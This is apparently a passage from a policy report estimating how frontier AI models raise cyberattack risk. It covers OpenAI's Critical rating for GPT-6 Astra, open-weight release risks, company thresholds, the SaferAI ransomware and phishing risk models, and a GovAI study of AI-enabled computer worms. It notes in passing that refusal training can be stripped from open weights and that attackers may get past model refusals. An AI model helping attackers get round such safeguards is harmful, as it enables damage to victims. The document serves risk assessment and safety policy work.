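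OpenAI was late in updating the framework. It said on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and held back some large training runs, while smaller-scale work continued. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

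Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether those requirements count as the standard the framework called for. Either way, OpenAI wrote them when it already had a very capable model it planned to release. Companies set thresholds in advance partly to avoid making such decisions under commercial pressure.

OpenAI's published summary of the safeguards also does not state how much risk remained or how much would have been too much, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

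### The same score in an open-weight model

Most of these protections would disappear if OpenAI published Astra's weights, because filters, monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training too.

An open-weight model can therefore be more dangerous than a closed one with a higher score. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 criminals each try to use a model for an attack. A closed model could complete 90% of the attacks, but its safeguards stop 98% of the criminals, so about 18 succeed. An open-weight model could complete only 40%, but nothing stops anyone from using it, so 400 succeed.

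If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI estimates, one with GPT-6 Astra's abilities could appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers can match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag was nearly seven months on whole simulated attacks and four months on short tasks. Whole attacks are closer to what the Critical rating describes, but AISI considers the lag measured on them weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests.

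Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still try to make the model itself less capable of attacks. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so the new model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement.

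The likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at other tasks. The reduction has one advantage over a refusal, because removing the model's safety training doesn't automatically restore the missing knowledge. But Wei and colleagues cheaply improved an open-weight model, which suggests that users may be able to get more than 81% from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

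Open-weight releases could also weaken the protections on closed models. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that blocking a request achieves little if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. A defender could reply that a few extra months of protection are most valuable in that situation.

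### Thresholds at other companies

Companies describe their thresholds quite differently. According to the Frontier Model Forum, as of February 2026, Anthropic's threshold covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. Google DeepMind's threshold was a model that gives attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm.

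OpenAI's Critical level is the easiest of these to test, because it describes things a model either can or can't do to a target. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to a measure of risk, but no hacking test can show whether a model meets it, because that requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and what damage they would do. Anthropic's falls between the two, and people could disagree about what counts as "significantly". The same test results could therefore put a model over one company's threshold but not another's.

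Most thresholds focus on help for unskilled attackers or on attacks that a model carries out alone. The Forum points out that they generally include little about skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. It also leaves open how to count small amounts of help given to very many beginners.

### Acting on a threshold without measuring risk

The Forum argues for capability thresholds as a practical compromise, because developers can test a model's capabilities before release. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training are easier to apply but are a worse guide to danger, and thresholds based on risk itself require forecasts that nobody can yet make reliably.

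The Astra case shows that a threshold can also change what a company does. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development, encrypted its weights, added monitoring and restricted access before anyone had used Astra for a serious attack. If it had waited for a reliable estimate of risk, it might have acted too late.

Critics reply that a threshold never measures risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong criticizing the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and objects to its focus on automation, since AI could greatly help human attackers before it could replace them. The post also says it is unclear how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

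The same critique gives a reason to worry less about models like Astra. When a developer hosts its own model, small-scale misuse will probably happen before any large attack, and the developer can withdraw the model once somebody notices. This is a good argument for releasing a closed model with close monitoring. It fails for open-weight models, which the developer cannot withdraw, and it is weak if the first serious misuse is also a very large attack.

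A threshold also hides differences between models on the same side of it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, although the newer model solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time and for less than half the cost. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so further increases in ability can't raise the rating.

The critics are right about what the rating measures. That is a reason to add an estimate of risk, but not to drop the threshold. Developers can use test results to decide when they need stronger safeguards, but not to determine whether those safeguards are sufficient.

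## Nine risk models that turn benchmark scores into expected damage

A risk estimate has to include several things that a capability threshold leaves out, such as how many people would attack, how often, how likely they would be to succeed and how much their victims would lose. In December 2025 a team led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried to estimate these factors for nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* links each factor to scores on two benchmarks, so that a test result can be converted into expected damage in dollars per year.

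*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the general method and the reasons for it. If a score implied a yearly damage figure, regulators could compare that figure with a limit, as they do with failure rates in aviation. US rules require failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Numbers also make mistakes easier to spot, because a forecast of a tenfold increase in harm is easier to refute than a forecast of "significant" harm.

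### The formula and the scenarios

For each kind of attack, the SaferAI team calculated

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

An actor can be one person or a gang. AI might change any of the four factors, for example by bringing in new criminals or letting existing ones attack more often.

To choose the scenarios, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and method. They kept combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to change noticeably with AI. Hobbyists attacking a power grid, for instance, did not make the list. The nine that did were:

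- phishing by an amateur
- data theft using bought passwords
- stealing logins to sell to other criminals
- flooding a company's systems with traffic
- ransomware against smaller companies
- ransomware against large companies
- sabotage of a regional electricity supplier
- sabotage of a major electricity supplier
- espionage by a leading state

The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. They included a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. The probability of success is then

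P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. AI therefore matters most at steps that often fail. Raising a step's chance from 50% to 75% makes the whole attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed, while raising another from 90% to 100% adds only 11%.

This treats every step as a complete success or a complete failure, but an intruder may get in and leave traces that make a later step harder.

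### Ransomware without AI

The researchers give the most detail on ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The attackers are groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources, and the victims have 75 to 250 employees. A group gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data and encrypts the company's files. It then demands a ransom to restore the files and keep the data private.

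To count the groups, the researchers started from about 700 criminal outfits that use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed 200 were groups of the right size and 40% of those attacked companies of this size. They also assumed that 40% of the remaining groups both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

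They estimated the number of attempts in three ways and got 150, 350 and 400 per group per year. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the lowest figure, which reflects how many attacks a group has time for. The figure of 350 assumed that one attempt in ten succeeds, but their own estimate of the success rate came out lower:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Finding a target and preparing | 100% |
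| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Finding important systems and data | 85% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the malware | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting files | 80% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% |

With a success rate of 6.4%, the calculation that gave 350 attempts would give about 550, which is above the researchers' plausible range.

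They put the cost of recovering from an attack at $650,000. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. Most of the damage is therefore disruption and repair, and the total is about $0.8 million. The baseline is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

As a check, the researchers scaled up the groups' implied ransom income to everyone in the business, about 3,000 people. This gave roughly $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransom payments recorded worldwide in 2024. The check supports the product of the factors but not each factor separately, because an overestimate of the number of groups could offset an underestimate of the number of attempts.

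### Linking the factors to test scores

The researchers looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench.

Cybench covers cryptography, web security, forensics and other areas. It rates a task's difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. This measure is rough because a tedious task can take a long time without being hard, and the fastest team may not be typical.

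A smaller study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had already tried to link Cybench to risk, but it covers only the chance that a criminal group successfully develops and deploys malware. Its researchers showed security experts the hardest Cybench task that an imaginary AI model could solve and asked how likely a group using that model would be to succeed. They repeated the question with harder tasks to link scores to probabilities. The SaferAI team extended this approach to whole attacks, including the number of attackers and the damage they do.

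To use such a link, the researchers had to express a real model's score as the hardest task it could solve, but models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which led Cybench in autumn 2025, had solved about 20 of the 37 tasks it attempted, so the researchers treated it as able to solve the 20 easiest. The hardest task in that range that they had asked about had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes.

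The conversion was cruder for BountyBench, which has no reliable measure of difficulty. The researchers ranked its 47 tasks from easiest to hardest with the help of language models. The best agent had found the flaws in five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14.

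### Nine experts and a language model

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates for the ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. Each had to give 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their figures.

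This took too much expert time to repeat for every scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different experts, such as a network defender and a malware analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so two estimates that are each 70% lower give a result that is 91% lower. The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total damage were far higher than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as high.

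The human experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities. Some thought that a lack of criminal connections, rather than a lack of skill, keeps people out of the ransomware business. For example, the ransomware gang LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected AI to bring in newcomers who worked without such a gang, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. The experts also disagreed about whether groups that could attack more often would want to, since more attacks could attract the police. A better hacking benchmark would not settle these disagreements, because they are about how criminals behave.

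Both methods produced some odd answers. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The language model sometimes predicted that an AI model able to solve harder tasks would help less, even though its instructions said that such an AI model could also solve all the easier ones. Its five "experts" agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but that means little because one model produced all five sets of answers.

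Nobody knows whether the humans or the language model came closer to the truth. If the humans did, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

### Combining the estimates

The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, a method based on repeated random sampling. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this 100,000 times gives a distribution of possible yearly damage. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert expects AI to help with every step, those estimates are multiplied with each other and not with another expert's.

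The table shows the results for the ransomware scenario. The figures with AI come from the language model. "Saturation" means that an AI model can reliably do all the tasks in both benchmarks.

| | Without AI | AI of autumn 2025 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
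| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product of these values | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Most likely total in the simulation | – | $103 million | $196 million |
| Middle 90% of simulated totals | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The baseline of $102 million is a product of most likely values, while the simulated $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so their closeness does not show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. Multiplying the most likely values at all three levels gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, damage is 2.5 times the baseline with the AI of autumn 2025 and nearly six times the baseline at saturation. These products are still not the expected damage, which is the average of the simulated totals. A few extremely high totals pull that average upwards.

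With the AI of autumn 2025, the top of the 90% range is about 200 times the bottom, and the range overlaps almost completely with the one for saturation. Comparing the levels can still be informative, because an error in the baseline number of groups would change both totals by roughly the same proportion.

### Higher risk in seven of nine scenarios

The researchers estimated that the AI of autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Their estimates of damage were higher still for AI that saturates the benchmarks.

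The exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where expected damage fell. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The researchers also found a statistical cause. The language model often gave a narrower range than the baseline had, and this can lower an average even when the most likely value rises. For quantities, they calculated the average as

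(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline runs from 1 to 100 attackers, with 10 most likely and an average of 23.5. If the language model estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 12, but gives a range of only 5 to 20, the average falls to about 12. The narrower range alone would cause this fall. The same problem lowered some factors in three other scenarios, so it may have hidden part of the increase there.

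No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. The researchers divided each increase among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth, which suits factors that are multiplied together. With the most likely values in the table, the probability of success accounts for nearly half of the rise from the baseline to saturation, and the number of groups accounts for about a third. The shares differed in other scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. A policy that only kept newcomers away from AI would therefore leave much of the estimated increase in place.

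The researchers found no clear sign that AI would help ransomware groups move on to larger companies. The results for electricity suppliers were mixed. More attackers went after large suppliers, but successful attacks grew less against large suppliers than against small ones.

### Weak links

The risk models use two benchmarks as proxies for every skill an attacker needs. In the ransomware scenario, for instance, the chance that a victim pays depends on the Cybench score, because the researchers reason that cryptography tasks give some idea of how well an attacker could encrypt files. They admit that neither benchmark is ideal for ransom negotiations, and that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either.

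The scenario with the largest increase was phishing, which depends on social engineering, the manipulation of people, and neither benchmark tests that. The language model's stated reason for the increase was that AI could already write personalised e-mails and research its targets. That may well be true, but it is general knowledge about AI, not a benchmark result. A model that did better on Cybench would not necessarily be better at phishing.

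The researchers also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders did not improve. The first assumption fits an open-weight model but exaggerates the danger of a closed one with effective safeguards. They suggest adding a factor to the formula for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Both assumptions make the estimates too high, while the language model's cautious estimates of quantities probably make them too low. The study does not show which effect is larger.

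People also find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate average damage, even though a few extremely costly attacks could account for much of the expected damage.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities. Even these uses require some care, because the benchmarks are worst at covering the scenario the researchers rank highest. The breakdown into factors is more useful than the totals. For example, someone who thinks that criminal connections limit the number of ransomware groups can change that number and see how much the total changes.

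### What happens when models solve the whole test

Within four months of the SaferAI study, Cybench had become too easy for models such as Mythos Preview, which got a perfect score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) rejected the benchmark for its own risk model because scores had reached about 93%.

They still considered BountyBench unsaturated because agents had found at most 5 of its 47 flaws. But that figure appears to be the 2025 result the SaferAI team had used, which came from an agent running OpenAI's o3. GPT-6 Astra has since found zero-days in real software, so current models would probably do far better, though we can't tell from the old score whether they would solve the whole benchmark.

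In the ransomware scenario, the uncertainty about BountyBench matters much more than the saturation of Cybench. Saturating Cybench alone raises the product of the most likely values by about 7%, from $258 million to $277 million. Saturating BountyBench alone more than doubles it, because the researchers tied the number of groups, the number of attempts and the early steps of the attack to that benchmark.

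The method gives the same estimate to every model that solves both benchmarks. A model that could barely do the hardest tasks would get the same damage figure as GPT-6.2 Astra, which can attack a whole network by itself. If more capable models help attackers more, this estimate is too low for the strongest ones, provided the study's other assumptions hold. Extending the scale would require a harder benchmark and new estimates for every factor that depends on it.

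In principle, researchers can now check the saturation estimates against real damage. Murray and colleagues see this as an advantage of using numbers, since a large predicted increase that never appeared would prompt a review. The ransomware scenario would be hard to check because the baseline number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40, so nobody would notice a rise from 10 to 18. Safeguards also limit access to the strongest models, so a smaller increase than predicted would not prove the estimates wrong.

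### A model built on its authors' own values

Anterola and colleagues wanted to express different companies' capability thresholds in a common unit, additional expected damage per year. Their formula is nearly the same as SaferAI's, but it uses a single number of attacks instead of the number of actors and the attempts each one makes. They cover all cybercrime, starting from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

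They divided this total among ten kinds of attack and chose values for how much a model like Mythos Preview would add to each. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the additional damage is $19.2 billion. Adding up all ten kinds and adjusting for who can use the model gives these totals:

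| Access to the model | Additional damage per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues say that these inputs are their own illustrative values. They adjusted the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the effect of each type of access. They did no random sampling, so each total is a single figure with no range.

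The AI model's hacking ability has little effect on the estimated damage. Of the $67.9 billion, $49.65 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware. An AI model that never completed a simulated attack on a company network would still add $49.9 billion. The finding that public access would cause more than $1 billion in damage therefore depends mainly on the assumption that AI adds 10% to 20% to the number of common attacks. Damage from common crimes alone would stay above $1 billion even if that assumed increase were almost 50 times too high, but Anterola and colleagues cite no measurement of how many attacks AI adds.

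For attacks on whole companies, they assumed a 60% chance of success because Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That range had no active defenders, so the figure is probably too high for real companies. When they instead multiplied the SaferAI estimates for the individual steps, they got 8.4%, and they did not resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower figure would cut the estimated damage from these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

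The two studies' baselines also differ widely. Scaling SaferAI's $102 million up to all ransomware, using the method its researchers applied to ransom income, gives about $3 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues assume $55 billion for ransomware against smaller companies alone.

They also propose a capability threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens. They require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from triggering the threshold. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets that condition.

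Their treatment of access is more useful than their totals because the SaferAI study assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access. They calculate that safeguards would have to cut attackers' use of a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access to bring the damage below $1 billion a year. The exact percentage depends on their assumptions, but auditors could measure how well safeguards limit use, for example by testing how often criminals pass identity checks or get past a model's refusals. Researchers could use the same measurements in the SaferAI formula in place of its assumption about access.

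## A risk model for one kind of attack: the computer worm

The SaferAI team and Anterola and colleagues each covered nine or ten kinds of attack and had to guess many of their numbers. Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied only computer worms, but in more depth, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. They asked how much more damage worms would do if AI enabled many more people to build one rare and powerful type of exploit.

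### The worms of 2017

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti looked only at worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines, and counted only the economic damage.

The main examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck about six weeks apart in 2017. WannaCry, apparently a North Korean attempt to raise money, infected about 230,000 computers within hours. Its makers had left a kill switch in the code, and a security researcher triggered it seven hours into the attack. NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that also spread to companies elsewhere. It infected roughly 670,000 computers and nearly wiped all of the shipping company Maersk's data.

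Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost between $1 billion and $4 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, which may make them the most expensive cyberattacks ever. The NotPetya figure comes mainly from an economic study by Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who found losses of $1.8 billion at eight companies and $7.3 billion among their customers. The $10 billion estimate may be too high because rival firms could have gained some of the lost business, or too low because the study left out governments and Ukrainian companies. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim, gives $2.6 billion.

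WannaCry could have done far more damage without its kill switch, as could NotPetya if Russia had not tried to confine it to Ukraine. Using simple extrapolations, Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage in such worst cases at $25 billion to almost $4 trillion. They doubt the highest figures because defenders would have reacted, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its machines fail. They settle on about $100 billion, partly because the insurer Lloyd's had estimated $85 billion to $193 billion for similar scenarios. Because computers are better protected now, Halstead and Righetti treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the damage from a worm today.

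### Capability, willingness and damage

The risk model divides threat actors into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. A class's capability is the probability that its members could launch such a worm within a year. Its willingness is the probability that at least one of them would do so if able. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The SaferAI formula multiplied numbers of attackers and attempts, but this one needs only the chance that at least one class attacks:

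expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack.

The model covers only the first major worm in a year. That worm might make a second less harmful by frightening people into improving their security, or it might make a second more likely because others would copy it. Halstead and Righetti saw no good way to model either effect.

They kept the model this simple on purpose, citing research showing that simple forecasting models usually do at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce.

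### The main bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making a destructive worm is what they call an "elite exploit". Such an exploit works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely, gives that code extensive control over the machine, and affects software on more than 10 million systems.

Halstead and Righetti's best evidence is a leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry used one of them within a month, and NotPetya followed in June. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti used contains no other major worms after 2008.

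Prices are also evidence that hackers working alone can't make elite exploits. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for one and usually sell it to governments. If lone hackers could make them, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

The leak also provides evidence against the argument. Anyone could download the stolen exploits, yet the two attacks that did serious damage both came from states. Many lone hackers would presumably have liked to launch such a worm, but none managed it in the few months before most users had installed the patch. Even WannaCry's state-backed makers left many errors in their code. The work that remains once a hacker has the exploit is evidently hard too. Halstead and Righetti estimate only an 8% chance that a lone professional who already had the exploit could finish that work within a year.

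The risk model assumes that an AI model that can write elite exploits can also help with the rest of the work, because both depend on programming skill. If it could help only with the exploits, the extra risk from lone hackers would be much smaller.

Based on the bottleneck argument, evaluators can test whether a model can help someone find an unknown flaw in widely used software and build an exploit with all four features. Existing tests cover only part of this. For example, ExploitBench supplies known flaws in a browser, and an attack through a browser normally requires the victim to open a web page. A perfect score on ExploitBench would therefore not show that a model can produce an elite exploit.

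### The survey

Halstead and Righetti supplemented their own estimates with a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, a mix of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", who had scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in July and August 2025, although two of the experts answered only a shorter version. All 13 superforecasters but only four of the experts answered a second round that winter.

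Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research, without the authors' own estimates. They then compared a world with no further progress in AI with one in which a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier models enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They were to assume that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards. These are the median answers from the first round:

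| Estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | Ability widely available |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a very damaging worm roughly tripled, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. Halstead and Righetti's risk model gives a smaller dollar increase, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, partly because it counts only the first major attack.

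All the figures in the right-hand column show what respondents expected if AI had this ability and anyone could use it. They are not evidence that any model has it. Someone who saw a one in five chance of those conditions being met, and who otherwise agreed with the superforecasters, would put the overall chance of a $10 billion worm at 7%, not 15%.

Halstead and Righetti did not think any model had met their condition by mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. They could not rule out that a model like Claude Mythos Preview would meet it if its weights were public and it had no safeguards. The median expert had expected the condition to be met in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both dates for each group). Halstead and Righetti now think these dates are too late.

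The condition was not met, so nobody can check the conditional forecasts against what happened in 2026. A year without a major worm would not show that the forecasts were too high.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The respondents' baseline estimates of expected yearly damage, without new AI, were $10 billion and $15 billion, which Halstead and Righetti call implausible. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion over 17 years, or less than $1 billion a year. Tiny probabilities of enormous disasters may explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected yearly total.

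The historical record is a weak check, though. Two major worms in 17 years could fit a true rate anywhere from one every 70 years to one every two or three years. Both worms also depended on the same leak, so they are not really independent cases.

The risk model's dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed damage per attack, which the survey didn't cover. Halstead and Righetti's review of past worms ends with a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, but their calculation for the survey respondents uses $1 billion to $150 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about $39 billion and $12 billion. That threefold difference is as large as the estimated effect of AI on the chance of a very damaging worm. It doesn't affect the ratio between the two scenarios, which is one reason to trust the ratio more than the totals.

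Willingness is even less certain. The table shows the median estimates of the chance that at least one actor in each class would launch a destructive worm within a year if it could:

| Threat actor | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Group of about ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State with about 100 hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
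| Leading state | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Each expert figure is the median of just four people's answers in the second round. Some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report, and respondents could not discuss their reasons with each other.

The risk model's low figure for organised groups is based on the argument that a worm that spreads everywhere attracts the police and makes less money than targeted theft. WannaCry brought in about $250,000, while North Korean hackers have since stolen up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. This is a good argument about criminals, but the same class includes terrorist groups, which may not care about money or arrest.

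These disagreements greatly change the estimated yearly chance of a major worm without new AI. The formula gives about 4% with the authors' median answers, 26% with the superforecasters' and 38% with the experts'. Most of the risk in the experts' estimate comes from leading states, which can already build elite exploits and would gain least from AI.

Another difficulty is that the model treats everyone in a class as equally capable. The 8% figure for lone professionals is the chance that all of them could do the remaining work, not the share who could. The difference matters because respondents thought there were between 10,000 and 100,000 such people. Suppose instead that a quarter of them could write the exploit with AI, as in the scenario, and that 8% of that quarter could finish the worm. Then 2% of lone professionals could do both. If ten were willing to attack, the chance that at least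 one was able to would be 18%, and if a hundred were willing, it would be 87%. Treating the whole class as one actor would give 2% at most. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate figure for the number of actors might have been better.

By the same arithmetic, 25% may be too high a safety threshold. A model that helped only 5% of lone professionals to write elite exploits would still give that ability to at least 500 people.

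### Which release policy would help

The survey also asked how two alternatives would compare with publishing the weights without safeguards. In the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and trains it to refuse requests for exploits. In the second, selected defenders, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, get an unrestricted version four months before the developer publishes the weights.

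The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers and worried that more sophisticated groups would steal the weights and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months was long enough for defenders.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that users install 90% of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months of release. A four-month head start could therefore be enough for flaws that the companies find and fix early, but not for those they find near the end of it. Most of the software in this scenario belongs to large companies, which repaired their own products fairly quickly during Project Glasswing. A head start would give little protection against flaws that defenders miss and attackers later find with the published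 model.

Over a longer period, AI might reduce the risk from worms, because developers can use it to remove flaws before they release new software. Halstead and Righetti think this benefit would begin after 6 to 12 months. Their formula for the added risk leaves out any benefit to defenders, so it fits the first few months better than later years.

### One path or many

Studying one path in depth lets readers check the reasoning against actual events. The SaferAI team had to rely on general hacking benchmarks, but Halstead and Righetti could start from two real attacks, ask what made them possible, and identify an ability to test for. They also found that some of the largest disagreements were about what attackers want, which no test of an AI model can settle.

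However, Halstead and Righetti's model estimates the risk at only one level of AI ability. A developer whose AI falls slightly short of that level can't use it to estimate the remaining risk, whereas the SaferAI method gives a figure for any benchmark score. Halstead and Righetti's model also doesn't estimate total cyber risk, since it excludes espionage, attacks on power grids and ordinary ransomware. They chose worms because they seemed especially dangerous, so their result doesn't apply to the average kind of attack.

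A narrow risk model can also miss similar threats. Halstead and Righetti left out worms that use AI to change their methods as they spread, and acknowledge that such worms might do comparable harm without an elite exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) argues that they could combine a worm's reach with attacks tailored to each target, which previously took expert teams a lot of time. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* reports that researchers have built a prototype in an isolated virtual environment. According to eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Anthropic warned in October that AI-powered worms could soon spread across smart gadgets. A developer that tested only for elite exploits could therefore declare a model safe from this kind of misuse when it could already help someone build an equally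 harmful adaptive worm.

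## What attackers have done with AI

Risk modelers have to guess how attackers will behave once AI gives them a new ability. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, researchers have also been able to compare test results with what attackers did.

### Phishing

By 2023 language models could write fluent, personalised messages, which seemed well suited to phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a resulting increase in phishing in two sets of figures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, recorded no notable increase in 2023 compared with 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, and fairly stable numbers after that.

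The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing e-mails was probably not what limited phishing, because attacks fell sharply when scammers lost their free domains but did not jump when they gained AI that could write e-mails almost for free. The researchers also allow that criminals may have been adopting AI gradually, in which case the rise in attacks would come later.

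Both sets of figures would miss some effects of AI. If a gang replaced its writers with a chatbot and sent the same number of messages, its costs would fall and more victims might reply, but the number of attacks would stay the same.

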